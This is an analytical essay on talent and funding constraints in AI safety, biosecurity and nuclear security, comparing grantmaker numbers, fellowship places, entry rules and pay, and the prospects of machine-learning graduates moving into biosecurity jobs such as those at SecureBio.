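*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team planned to award over $100 million in 2026. If the remaining $900 million or so went to AI safety, that would be $15 million to $30 million for each AI safety grantmaker, counting those who work for other funders.

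Funding another salary would evidently not solve the problem quickly, since Coefficient Giving could already pay for more staff than it had. It kept recruiting after the May round closed. In July it advertised for grantmakers and a chief of staff in Washington, as the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026) records, and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. Those jobs were in a new team, so they don't show that the May round failed. By August it was also advertising for recruiters, including headhunters, which is better evidence that hiring itself had become a bottleneck.

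Figures for how many of the May posts Coefficient Giving filled by the autumn, and how many people applied, would be even better evidence. If it filled them all within three months, it had merely been growing fast. If half stayed empty despite hundreds of applications, either suitable people are rare or its standard is too high.

The funder says a suitable recruit would add a great deal. Each grantmaker is responsible for at least $10 million a year on average, and some have handled more than $50 million in their first year. At $10 million each, ten recruits would handle $100 million a year. Their contribution would be smaller than that, because colleagues would have given away some of the money anyway. A recruit adds the difference between what their grants achieve and what the money would otherwise have done, which could be large if the money would have sat unspent.

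Coefficient Giving also looks for people to fund. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, which invites founders to take on AI safety problems "that no one owns". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, the project offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. A $20 million grant would be fifty times ALLFED's $400,000 gap. ALLFED already has founders, a team and costed projects, but it works in a field that Coefficient Giving has chosen not to fund.

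### How much experience a grantmaker needs

Whether grantmakers are scarce depends partly on how experienced they must be. 80,000 Hours suggests that people first become excellent generalists in a field, perhaps by rising to a management job at an AI company, and only then consider making grants. Probably Good, another career adviser, also treats grantmaking as work that people move into later from other careers. If they are right, most of the juniors fellowships turn away are years from being able to work as grantmakers.

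Some grantmakers disagree. Hazell has written that Coefficient Giving was his first full-time AI safety job after graduate school. Jake Mendel, who works on its technical AI safety grants, thinks even junior grantmakers can help improve an underdeveloped strategy. The May round was open to all levels of seniority, and most of the roles didn't require deep technical expertise.

Critics worry that grantmakers in AI policy have rarely done any advocacy themselves. One grantmaker, whom *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* doesn't name, offered three reasons for hiring young people anyway:

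- Experienced people in AI safety are scarce and usually have better things to do.
- Experienced people from outside don't always share the funder's aims or work out well.
- Advocates learn little about what works, because the effects of policy work are slow and hard to trace.

The grantmaker had also started young, and so had some personal stake in the answer. The first reason is the most convincing, since a senior researcher who becomes a grantmaker may leave several juniors without a supervisor. The third is weaker, because if even advocates can't tell which campaigns succeeded, a newcomer reading their proposals can hardly judge better, and the advocates at least know which colleagues are competent. Nobody seems to have compared the results of grants made by junior and senior staff.

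A funder has good reason to be selective, because a grantmaker's mistakes are expensive. Suppose the best candidate would allocate $10 million a year and a weaker one would achieve 20 per cent less with the same money. Hiring the weaker one would lose $2 million worth of good a year, many times a grantmaker's salary. That favours waiting if the better candidate will turn up soon. But if the $10 million would otherwise go unspent, hiring the weaker candidate would still achieve $8 million worth of good.

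Coefficient Giving thinks there may be only a few years left to prepare for transformative AI, so on its own reasoning, delay is harmful and it should accept some weaker candidates. The main counterargument is that a bad grant can also do harm, for example by backing a clumsy political campaign.

Funders may also be unable to train people faster. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in size. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that faster growth would lower the quality of the work, though neither funder has said so. If that guess is right, even a suitable unpaid recruit would soon add little, and the funders would lack supervisors, like many of the organisations they support.

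### Why applicants see a shortage of money

A funder short of staff can look just like a funder short of money to an applicant. Suppose a funder has $100 million and five grantmakers, each of whom can investigate 20 proposals a year. It receives 300 proposals for $500,000 each, and half of them deserve funding, but only a full investigation can show which. The grantmakers investigate 100 proposals and fund 50 of them for $25 million. Another 100 good proposals get a refusal or no answer, and $75 million is left unspent.

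Doubling the budget would change nothing for those applicants, but with twice as many grantmakers the funder would make 50 more grants. Yet all 100 would probably conclude, correctly from their position, that the field is short of money.

Small organisations probably suffer most when a funder is short of staff. A grantmaker who has to place $10 million a year can make ten grants of $1 million or 125 grants of $80,000, the cost of one ALLFED post. Checking a small grant takes less time, but not twelve times less, so a busy grantmaker has a reason to prefer large ones.

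Coefficient Giving had a flexible budget for its first open call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers. It had expected to award about $5 million, but after receiving 474 applications it awarded $13 million to 28 organisations, and its other funds expected to support up to 16 more. Few of the rejected organisations can therefore have been turned down for lack of money. Staff and partner teams gave 111 applications a closer look. The other 363 did not get past the first stage, and some may have been good proposals that needed more of the reviewers' time.

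A funder can run short of money and reviewers' time at once. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes advising SFF on its grants in three rounds. In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applicants. In 2024 there were plenty, and by 2025 there were even more, many of them growing beyond what SFF could support. He worked well over the required hours in the last two rounds and still couldn't properly investigate every promising application.

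ALLFED's experience with Coefficient Giving shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart from outside. One supporter contacted someone at Coefficient Giving about ALLFED's difficulties and got no reply, as might happen at an overstretched funder. But several Coefficient Giving teams later discussed ALLFED's appeal and concluded it wasn't a fit. ALLFED has never received a grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and says nobody has given it a direct reason. Hiring more grantmakers probably wouldn't change this unless the funder also took an interest in resilience.

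The lack of grantmakers may soon matter more. Coefficient Giving reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Much of the expected money would come from people who own shares in AI companies. In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledges of Anthropic's seven co-founders at $37.8 billion, assuming the company went public at its valuation at the time. Giving that away over ten years would take 378 grantmakers if each handled $10 million a year, over six times the highest estimate of the number in AI safety. But much of the money may go to other causes, and larger grants would need fewer people.

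*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) linked the next wave of funding to two stock-market listings. Anthropic had gone public by late November, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Chen asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose around 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and would have guessed higher. Chen also suspects that Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's biggest funder, has much of his wealth tied to AI. After such a crash, Coefficient Giving could have enough grantmakers but too little money for them to give away.

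## Fellowships compared across fields: places, entry requirements, pay and prestige

Few juniors can expect to become grantmakers or found an organisation, so their choice between fields is mostly a choice between fellowships. AI safety looks far more popular by number of applicants. MATS had 2,203 in its summer 2026 round alone, while the best-known biosecurity fellowship had a little over 270 for the whole year. But programmes differ in who can apply, what they pay and how many people they take. Any of these differences could produce a gap in applications even if the same number of people cared about each problem.

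### Biosecurity programmes

The best-known biosecurity fellowship is Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity (ELBI). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025) lists the 25 people in the 2026 class and their employers. Ten worked for governments or international bodies, such as the CDC, the European Commission and the World Health Organization. Others came from RAND, SecureBio and GovAI. The programme is part-time and includes three workshops of several days each and chances to meet senior people. It mainly connects people who already work in or near the field, so it is a poor guide to how many people want to enter it.

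The Center for Health Security still requires a graduate degree, doctoral study or three years of relevant work for its 2027 class, so a master's student without that work experience can't apply.

Other biosecurity programmes have similar rules. The Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons requires a graduate degree or doctoral study in a related field. The Brown Pandemic Center's *Fellowship Announcement* offers early- and mid-career professionals $30,000 for a year. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, aimed its *Fellowship, Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp (2026)* at people with backgrounds in fields such as national security and global health.

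Newer programmes are closer to the AI safety model. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes eight weeks of full-time research in Cambridge on biological risks that AI could make worse. Fellows get a mentor and a research manager. According to EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub*, applicants need only be 18 or older, although the organisers think the programme especially suits PhD students and professionals from neighbouring fields. In autumn 2026, MATS added a biosecurity track that is also about biological risk from AI. Both programmes probably draw some applicants who would otherwise have applied to work on AI safety.

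The Horizon Fellowship places people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington to work on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. The call for 2027, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), doesn't give the number of applicants or of places in biosecurity. It divides fellows into three levels. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience and no PhD, can work only at think tanks, for six months. More experienced fellows get a year and may be able to renew. A recent graduate therefore can't use Horizon to work on biosecurity in Congress or a federal agency.

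### Nuclear programmes

The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship is the most obvious route into nuclear policy for someone with only a bachelor's degree. Fellows spend six to nine months with one of more than two dozen organisations in Washington. The programme has awarded 226 fellowships since 1987, or about six a year (Scoville Peace Fellowship, 2025). Fellows choose a member of the programme's board as a mentor, according to Whitman College's *Scoville Peace Fellowship*. The executive director and the policy director of the Arms Control Association, a Washington non-profit, are both former fellows, but the programme is too small to be good evidence of what a typical career looks like.

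The Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, supports up to two younger scholars a year. Each leads a research project of their own design, with mentoring from the council's experts. The stipend for postdoctoral fellows in 2026–27 is $101,000 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship*).

The NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, has a much larger programme, which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) runs. Fellows work for a year, mostly in NNSA offices. PNNL's *National Nuclear Security Administration Graduate Fellowship Program Class of 2024–2025 Annual Report* describes fellows who reviewed exports of nuclear technology or helped to detect smuggling, and others who worked on modernising warheads. About 54 per cent had policy backgrounds. If that share held in the next class of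 72, about 39 places went to such people, more than six times as many as Scoville offers. Many of them may have worked on weapons programmes, budgets or communications rather than on preventing nuclear war.

The table converts pay to monthly amounts and includes MATS for comparison.

| Programme | Places a year | Applicants | Who can apply | Length | Monthly pay | Mentoring | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
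| ELBI, 2026 | 25 | Over 270 | Graduate degree, doctoral study or three years' work | A year, part-time | No salary | Workshops and networking | Most already work in or near the field |
| ERA's AI and biosecurity fellowship | Unknown | Unknown | Anyone aged 18 or over | 8 or 10 weeks | About £2,840, plus housing and meals | Mentor and research manager | Unknown |
| Horizon, 2027 | Unknown | Unknown | People with knowledge of a relevant technology | 6 or 12 months | $6,500 (junior) to over $15,800 (senior) | Supervisor at host organisation | Over 90% in policy or government |
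| Scoville | About 6 | Unknown | People with a bachelor's degree | 6 to 9 months | $4,283 | Board member | Unknown |
| Stanton, at the Council on Foreign Relations | Up to 2 | Unknown | Younger scholars | 12 months | About $8,400 (postdoctoral) | Council's experts | Unknown |
| NNSA, 2025–26 class | 72 | Over 650 | US citizens with a degree | 12 months | About $4,800 to $6,700 | Supervisor and mentors | About 70% of the previous class in national security |
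| MATS | About 300 | 2,203 in one round | People at any career stage | 10 to 12 weeks | $6,400, plus housing and meals | Mentor and research manager | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 in AI safety or security |

The figures for fellows' later work measure different things. "National security" covers work from arms control to bomb design, and most ELBI fellows already had relevant jobs before they started. Anthropic's fellowship, which isn't in the table, has a narrower measure of success, which is whether fellows joined the company. Over 40 per cent of its first cohort did.

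AI safety's lead in applicants is smaller when measured per place. MATS had about 17 applicants per offer in summer 2026, compared with about 11 per place at ELBI and about nine at the NNSA programme. That is less than twice the ratio at either of the others, even though the single MATS round drew eight times as many applicants as ELBI.

### Fewer applicants or narrower entry rules

Suppose 1,000 people want to work on AI safety and another 1,000 on biosecurity, and 300 in each group have the graduate degree or experience that ELBI requires. An AI safety fellowship open to anyone could get 1,000 applications, while a biosecurity fellowship with ELBI's rules could get at most 300. The biosecurity fellowship would look less than a third as popular, even though the same number of people wanted to work in each field.

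The NNSA fellowship is the closest thing to a test of this. Its 2024–25 class had 333 applicants, 40 per cent more than the year before, for 65 places. The next class was the first to include people with only a bachelor's degree, and applications rose to more than 650 for 72 places. The acceptance rate fell from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent.

The rule change probably explains only part of the rise. If applications had grown by another 40 per cent under the old rules, there would have been about 466, which leaves about 184 to attribute to the new rules. PNNL had also been rebuilding its contacts with universities after the pandemic, and its report doesn't give the number of applicants with only a bachelor's degree.

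PNNL's entry rules for 2027–28 may provide a second test. They cover only current graduate students and people who were in a graduate programme within the previous 18 months. If the laboratory has closed the route for bachelor's graduates, applications should fall. But it may just be advertising that route separately, as it did in an undated flyer for a "post-bachelor's fellowship".

Every NNSA fellow must be able to get a security clearance, which requires American citizenship and no use of federally illegal drugs for 12 months, even in states that allow them. MATS and ERA, by contrast, help foreign fellows with visas.

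Acceptance rates also depend on how much work it takes to apply. ELBI asks for a personal statement, an essay of up to 1,000 words, two letters of recommendation and a short video, while the first MATS form takes most people one to two hours. ELBI takes applications once a year, whereas MATS now runs three rounds a year. A programme that asked every applicant for two letters would receive fewer casual applications, so its acceptance rate would be higher.

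However, entry rules don't easily explain changes over time. The Center for Health Security opened ELBI to nearly all countries in 2022, when it reported 228 applicants for 30 places. The number of applicants reached a record of about 350 for the 2024 class, then fell to just over 300 for 2025 and just over 270 for 2026. Over roughly the same period, from summer 2024 to summer 2026, completed applications to MATS rose by 87 per cent.

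Unless ELBI tightened its rules after 2024, the fall of almost a quarter in applicants is a sign that fewer eligible people wanted a place. Some may still have been interested in biosecurity but preferred newer programmes such as ERA's. The American agencies that supply many ELBI fellows also lost staff in 2025. With about 270 applicants, small shifts like these could explain the whole fall.

ELBI's entry rules also fit poorly with what its funder says about credentials elsewhere. Coefficient Giving, under its former name of Open Philanthropy, has supported the programme, but its biosecurity team says that a lack of credentials rarely holds back the projects it most wants to fund. Both positions are reasonable, because a network for professionals and a search for founders need different people. But a student who reads the team's appeal for founders and then looks for a biosecurity fellowship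 may well find that ELBI, the famous one, is closed to them.

Open entry rules let some undergraduates into AI safety fellowships, but many more apply and have to compete with people who have far longer CVs, which helps explain the low acceptance rates. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* profiles 24 people in its AI programme, three of whom describe themselves as undergraduates. The other fellows include several people with doctoral training, a former adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office and someone who spent a decade at Google.

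### Pay during and after a fellowship

Fellowship stipends aren't clearly higher in AI safety. For winter 2027, MATS pays $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 in the autumn round. It also provides a separate research budget for computing of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and up to $8,000 on the others. Horizon's junior fellows earn slightly more per month than MATS fellows. PNNL's *NGFP Benefits* lists a salary of $68,200, or about $5,700 a month, for fellows who have a master's degree or are still in graduate study.

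MATS is more generous than it looks next to these fellowships because it also covers housing and meals in Berkeley or London. But it pays only about $17,500 for 12 weeks, whereas an NNSA fellow has a salary for a year. Fellows who get a MATS extension receive $7,680 a month for another 6 to 12 months, so the difference in security may be temporary. It still matters to someone who has to give up a job or a lease before knowing whether they will get the extension.

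Scoville pays the least of the full-time programmes in Washington. The Scoville Peace Fellowship (2026) offered $4,283 a month, two-thirds of the MATS stipend. Fellows also get health insurance, but they have to find their own housing in an expensive city. A graduate who was equally interested in both fields but had no savings would have good reason to choose MATS.

ERA allows a fairer comparison because it runs programmes in both fields in the same city. *About the Fellowship* lists £10,000 for ten weeks of AI research in winter 2027, or £1,000 a week. The biosecurity programme paid £5,250 for eight weeks, according to *AIxBiosecurity Fellowship (Winter 2026)*. *AIxBio Research Fellowship* describes a ten-week version at the same yearly rate of £34,125, or about £656 a week. But the biosecurity fellows get housing and all their meals, while the AI programme provides meals only during working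 hours and its page doesn't mention housing. Rent could easily use up most of the £344 weekly difference.

Pay for first jobs at AI safety and biosecurity non-profits overlaps almost completely. Kairos has offered generalists in AI safety $105,000 to $145,000, and SecureBio offered a bioinformatics engineer with at least two years' experience $110,000 to $150,000. But engineers can usually command higher pay than generalists, so biosecurity may pay less for the same skills. The NNSA pays someone with a doctorate $80,200, well below both ranges, though this is for a training year and comes with paid leave and benefits.

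Horizon offers at least $190,000 to fellows with about 12 or more years' experience, who will mostly advise senior officials or lead teams. Kairos's advertised salaries for heads of teams work out at roughly $140,000 to $190,000. Unlike a charity or a ministry, an AI company can add shares to a salary. Few employees will own nearly as much as Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away, but even a small stake could matter more than any difference between fellowship stipends.

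Horizon has raised pay most for people with experience. *2026 Horizon Fellowship* lists $113,000 for fellows and $75,000 for juniors. A year later, the programme offers fellows $130,000 (up 15 per cent) and juniors $78,000 (up 4 per cent), and it has added the senior level. These changes would make sense if experienced people who understand new technologies were scarce and juniors were easy to find. But this is one programme over one year, and its funders may have had more to spend.

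### Why more people apply to AI safety

Stipends can't be the main reason people choose one field over another, because SPAR is unpaid and still among the most popular programmes. It got 6,000 applications for its latest round, about nine times as many as the NNSA programme, which offers a salaried year. But SPAR is also easier to combine with a job or a degree, since it is part-time and remote, and people outside the United States can apply.

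Later earnings are a more plausible attraction. Habryka argued that people increasingly see MATS as a route to prestigious, well-paid jobs, and MATS advertises mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. An applicant could want both to reduce the danger from AI and to get one of those jobs. Selectors are unlikely to learn from an application form how much each motive counts, because applicants don't write that they are applying mainly for the money.

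Prestige is harder to compare, because a programme can be famous within its field and unknown outside it. *TWO BIODEFENSE STUDENTS EARN DISTINGUISED FELLOWSHIP* (Fletcher, 2025) calls ELBI the most prestigious fellowship in biosecurity. Fletcher was reporting the success of two students at her own university, but the strength of each ELBI class supports her claim. Applications fell despite this reputation. A computer-science student has probably heard of Anthropic and is much less likely to have heard of ELBI.

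Campus recruitment may explain more of the gap among students. AI safety has a network of university groups, some with money for members' projects. The NNSA programme also recruits on campus. Its staff held 87 events with 71 partner universities for the 2024–25 class, and people from those universities filled 88 per cent of the places. PNNL (2026) describes how Maribel Quintana saw a flyer at New Mexico State University, went to an information session and applied as soon as she got home. Two of her brothers later also became fellows.

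The 88 per cent may overstate the effect of campus recruitment, because PNNL presumably chose partners that already taught relevant subjects, and their students might have applied anyway. Knowing what share of all applicants came from those universities would show whether their students were more likely to be chosen than others. If the share was 50 per cent, they were much more likely. If it was also about 88 per cent, the events may have brought in applicants but didn't improve their chances of selection.

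Much of the recent surge in applications to SPAR is probably explained by the belief that AI matters most. Many newcomers linked their applications to Claude Mythos or the attack on Hugging Face. These events made the danger from AI easier to imagine and introduced the subject to people who had never considered working on it, without raising SPAR's pay or loosening its entry requirements. The surge can't explain why AI safety was already ahead of other fields, and a pandemic or a nuclear crisis might cause a similar surge in one of them.

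Having more places also attracts applicants. MATS takes about 300 people a year, nearly three times as many as ELBI, the NNSA programme, Scoville and the Council on Foreign Relations' Stanton fellowship combined. Someone with limited time for applications will sensibly favour the field with more openings. Programmes also add places when many good people apply. A funder that created 100 entry-level places in nuclear policy might find plenty of candidates who currently see no point in applying, as the NNSA did when it admitted bachelor's graduates.

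### Evidence that could separate the explanations

MATS may already have some of the best evidence in its application data. In autumn 2026 its biosecurity and AI safety fellows get the same stipend, housing and programme length, and all apply through MATS. If the biosecurity track drew far fewer applicants per place than the other tracks, neither pay nor MATS's name could be the reason. The result would still need careful interpretation, because people can select several tracks and MATS recruits mainly among people interested in AI. ERA could make a similar comparison between its two programmes.

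Recent pay rises offer another test of how strongly applicants respond to pay. Horizon raised pay by 15 per cent for experienced fellows and 4 per cent for juniors. If the response is strong, its applications for 2027 should have grown faster among experienced applicants than among juniors. MATS's pay rise is a less useful test because it came during a surge of interest in AI that would have raised applications anyway.

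A survey could test how pay and belief in a field each affect students' choices. Researchers would show students pairs of imaginary fellowships that differ at random in field, stipend, length and chance of a later job, and ask which they would choose. If half the students chose AI safety over biosecurity when both paid $6,400 a month, but only 30 per cent did when biosecurity paid $8,000, pay would clearly matter. If the share hardly moved, a funder would do better to spend the extra $1,600 a month on more places or on reaching students who have never heard of the field. The sample would have to include people who haven't applied anywhere, since existing AI safety applicants have already made their choice.

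No published study seems to have compared fellowships across these fields by places, entry requirements, pay or prestige. MATS's calls for applications give no numbers for the biosecurity track, and Horizon's call doesn't divide its fellows by field or level.

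## Moving from machine learning or AI policy into another field

People turned down by AI safety fellowships may have better luck in a field with fewer applicants, if employers there will accept the skills they already have. For example, on 23 October 2025, *Software Engineering at SecureBio* announced two jobs at the biosecurity non-profit that didn't require a biology background.

### SecureBio's software jobs

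One was for a bioinformatics engineer at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, SecureBio's project to detect pandemics early. Each week the project sequences the mixture of genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. This method, called metagenomic sequencing, can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. The engineer would run the programs that process tens of billions of these sequences, find ways to pick out worrying ones and build AI tools to rank them.

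Besides two years' experience, SecureBio asked for expertise in three of nine areas. Only two of the nine involved biology, so a programmer could qualify through general programming, data analysis and cloud computing. SecureBio ideally wanted someone who knew both software and bioinformatics, but was open to people who were very strong in one and wanted to learn the other. A programmer would need to learn what the sequences represent, what errors sequencing machines make, and why one unfamiliar sequence is alarming when most are harmless.

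The other job, SecureBio's *Software Engineer, AI Safety and Biosecurity*, was to test what new AI models can do in biology. The engineer would run the organisation's tests on each model, often before its release, refer strange results to experts and keep a dashboard up to date. The job required one to two years of professional programming and some basic statistics. A background in the life sciences was an advantage but not a requirement.

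SecureBio has since advertised similar work for much more experienced people.

| Advertised | Job | Experience | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Bioinformatics engineer | 2 or more years | $110,000–150,000 |
| October 2025 | Software engineer, AI safety and biosecurity | 1 to 2 years | $70,000–115,000 |
| 2026 | Software engineer, high-performance pipelines | Google level 4 or 5 | $165,000–190,000 |
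| 2026 | Senior cloud infrastructure engineer | Google level 5 or 6 | $195,000–220,000 |
| 2026 | Senior software engineer, AI benchmarking | 5 or more years | $180,000–245,000 |

The 2026 advertisements have no exact dates, but SecureBio renamed the observatory SecureBio Detection on 9 March 2026. The advertisements for the two detection jobs use the new name, and the AI job appeared on a job board at about the same time as another post that uses the new name.

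SecureBio's detection jobs don't require biology, according to *SecureBio Detection is Hiring Software Engineers*. They require engineers who can more than double the capacity of a system that already handles over 50 billion pairs of sequences a week, while cutting its processing time from about 12 hours to two. Both jobs are above the equivalent of Google's level 3, where the company usually hires new graduates, so they are not entry-level.

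The change is sharper in AI evaluation, where SecureBio asks for at least five years' experience for its *Senior Software Engineer, AI Benchmarking* job. Both ends of the pay range have more than doubled since the 2025 advertisement. This suggests good evaluation engineers are hard to find, though SecureBio is also paying for more seniority. It may have filled the earlier job with a junior engineer and now need someone to lead the work.

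### What Kaufman brought from Google

Jeff Kaufman, who leads the detection project, had no formal training in biology after the ninth grade. He left Google on 10 June 2022 and started at the observatory the following Monday, according to *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2022). He reviewed the move in *My Mid-Career Transition into Biosecurity* (October 2023).

Kaufman had been a programmer for 14 years, mostly working on advertising and web performance, and had led a team of six. His skills in programming, technical writing, experimental design, project management and data analysis were all useful in his new job, though he wished he knew more data analysis. He learned nearly all the biology at work, as he had earlier learned how online advertising works.

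He chose the observatory after asking people in biosecurity what the field lacked. He concluded that the project had many good people but was too academic and had too little experience building things quickly. He also wanted to work in person in Boston, and thought the effective altruism community was putting too much into AI compared with biology. His years of public writing helped, because people knew what to expect from him. He doubted that his side project on air filtration had made much difference.

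A recent computer science graduate who had specialised in machine learning asked whether they could make the same move. Kaufman replied that long experience elsewhere had made up for his lack of biology. He said the field could more easily take on less experienced people if it were more mature and had many senior staff looking for someone to mentor. He also warned that hiring outsiders works only if enough of their colleagues are trained in the subject.

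The same shortage of supervision limits junior hiring in AI safety. A senior programmer can ask a biologist the occasional question, but a new graduate also needs help with the programming. A computer science student at Yale who responded to the 2025 announcement had already concluded they weren't experienced enough for SecureBio, despite a year at Palantir and Amazon.

### Which skills other fields can use

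Python and data analysis are useful in all three fields. In biosecurity, they are most of what SecureBio's software jobs require. In nuclear security, the Stimson Center expects employers to need people who can analyse data and run simulations to compare the cost and effectiveness of ways to protect a site. A machine-learning graduate would first have to learn how a nuclear site works. For example, the computers that cybersecurity staff protect there control physical machinery and fail in different ways from an office network. Resilience researchers need to model harvests after a nuclear winter, so a newcomer would need some agricultural or climate science. The larger obstacle at the resilience charity ALLFED is a lack of money for salaries.

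Experience of model evaluation is useful in fewer jobs. An engineer can run a biology test without being a biologist, but can't easily write one. Even specialists score under 15 per cent on SecureBio's hardest set of questions, often because the answers depend on unpublished knowledge. Donoughe writes in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that a virologist now directs SecureBio's AI group. In June 2026 LatchBio, a company that builds biology tests for AI developers, advertised for scientists to judge which requests to an AI model are dangerous. The job title was "bioinformatics engineer", but applicants needed deep expertise in a subject such as biosecurity, pathogen genomics or public health.

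Evaluators may soon need even more laboratory training. Donoughe expects AI models to outperform the experts who write the questions, so his former group is working on tests in which models predict the results of new experiments. Someone has to carry out those experiments to check the answers. For tests about nuclear weapons, some of the knowledge juniors lack is secret, so a junior without a security clearance couldn't judge whether an answer was correct. There is little sign that resilience groups want model evaluators.

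Policy writers can apply their skill to any technical danger. Someone who has explained AI risks to officials could write about screening orders for synthetic DNA, or about mirror bacteria, where Bakerlee sees room for newcomers. Nuclear policy takes longer to learn because it depends heavily on the details of weapons, old treaties and the politics of countries such as Russia and China. Someone who also has to learn Russian or Chinese may need years. Nuclear think tanks also have little money for salaries. In resilience, a policy writer could draft government plans for feeding people after a disaster, but ALLFED has no room for more policy volunteers.

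Knowledge of how legislatures work transfers more easily than knowledge of AI policy. Congress passes bills on DNA screening, reactor security or emergency food supplies through much the same procedures as bills on AI. But the committees, agencies and officials differ between fields, and someone who knows Brussels well may have to learn how Washington works from scratch. Employers also told MATS that many juniors in AI governance lack this knowledge.

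Biosecurity funders probably want project management skills most, since someone has to buy and distribute respirators on schedule. Large security upgrades at nuclear sites and plans for emergency food production also need these skills. A three-month AI safety fellowship project is poor preparation for such work because fellows have usually managed only their own time, while a stockpile manager has to deal with suppliers, warehouses and ministries.

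### Advice to switch fields

Ajeya Cotra, in *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2025), nevertheless suggested that some generalists should leave AI safety for biosecurity. She put the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent) at about 20 to 30 per cent from AI and 1 to 3 per cent from biology. But she thought biology was much more neglected and offered more straightforward work, such as stockpiling protective equipment. She acknowledged that biosecurity wasn't her field and that she had taken the figures largely from a colleague.

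At the midpoint of each range, the risk from AI is about 12 times as large as the biological risk. Other things being equal, someone who could remove the same share of either risk should therefore stay in AI safety. But an applicant who would displace somebody 90 per cent as good would add only a tenth of the value of their work to AI safety. If they could instead fill a biosecurity job that would otherwise stay empty, the two choices would be worth about the same.

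David Thorstad disputed the premise in a reply, writing that there was little evidence of existential risk from biology. Cotra's colleague gave mirror life as a counterexample. People who share Thorstad's doubts have less reason to switch. Cotra's advice also suits few of the juniors whom fellowships reject, because she was addressing people who were already good at operations, research or writing. She thought a move would particularly suit people with training in physics, materials science or mechanical engineering, which most machine-learning graduates don't have.

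### Degrees, citizenship and clearance

Many nuclear security employers could probably relax their degree requirements. The Stimson Center recommends that the armed forces, the NNSA and the power industry work out which qualifications each job really needs. People with a two-year degree or no degree could then prove their ability in other ways, for example at a hackathon. Employers should also check whether their hiring software and procedures reject suitable people.

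To bring in career-changers, the paper recommends that employers identify skills that carry over from other industries and pay for training to "nuclearize" new recruits. A programmer without a nuclear degree would benefit if employers applied this approach to software skills. But the paper also advises employers to look for industries with many middle-aged workers, because the nuclear workforce has too few people in mid-career. A 23-year-old programmer would join an age group that is already well staffed. These are proposals, and applicants still have to meet employers' current requirements.

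A citizenship requirement is harder to get around than a degree requirement. Jobs that involve classified information about American weapons generally require a security clearance, and clearances are normally open only to US citizens. Even citizens may wait a long time for one. The Stimson Center notes that a RAND study identified possible bias in the vetting process as a subject for further research. Some employers open internship applications very early and find unclassified work for interns, which helps with the delay but doesn't remove the citizenship requirement.

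Biosecurity work is less often secret, but visas can still be an obstacle. SecureBio's advertisement for the bioinformatics job welcomes applicants from overseas, but the job is in person in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and SecureBio doesn't sponsor visas for it. The AI evaluation job could be done from anywhere in the world, with lower pay in most other countries. A foreign applicant who loses a place at MATS, which helps its fellows with visas, may therefore find that the easiest biosecurity job to take is one that also involves AI.

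### A computer science graduate with three openings

Suppose an American graduated in computer science in summer 2025 and then completed one AI safety project testing how language models respond to dangerous questions. Several fellowships turned them down. They are now considering three kinds of job that SecureBio has advertised.

| Opening | What SecureBio asked for | When they might qualify |
|---|---|---|
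| Operations associate | Title and duties depend on experience | Now |
| AI evaluation engineer, 2025 version | 1 to 2 years of professional programming | After a year |
| Metagenomics scientist | Doctorate and 2 years' experience, or master's and 5 years | After about 7 years |

The graduate could apply for the operations job immediately, but their degree would be of little use in it.

The evaluation job is a much better fit. Their project would count in their favour, especially if they had used Inspect, the open-source testing framework that SecureBio uses. They still need a year of paid programming, which they could get at an ordinary software company. Another three-month fellowship would teach them more about AI safety but wouldn't meet the requirement.

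By the time the graduate had worked for a year, SecureBio had raised its requirement for similar work to five years' experience. Its 2026 advertisement counts open-source programming, so the graduate could gain some of that experience outside a job. They could also wait for another post like the bioinformatics one, which would take two years to qualify for.

SecureBio's *Metagenomics Scientist* role requires extensive hands-on experience of preparing and sequencing samples, so programming skill alone would not be enough. Qualifying would take seven years, through either a five-year doctorate and two years of work or a two-year master's and five years of work. SecureBio's *Senior Research Associate* role, which pays $90,000 to $100,000, is quicker to reach because it requires a bachelor's degree and four years in a laboratory, or a master's and two. The graduate would still need to find a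 first laboratory job, or a master's programme willing to take a computer scientist.

### Whether jobs in AI and biology relieve the shortage

Model evaluation jobs may do more to enlarge the AI job market than to relieve biosecurity's shortages. SecureBio started its AI programme because AI companies wanted help understanding what their models could do in biology, and it now works with all the leading ones. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists the senior benchmarking job under both AI safety and biosecurity, and also advertises a senior software job on chemical and biological risks at Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither job involves making respirators or cleanrooms, and people who already test AI models are the obvious candidates for both.

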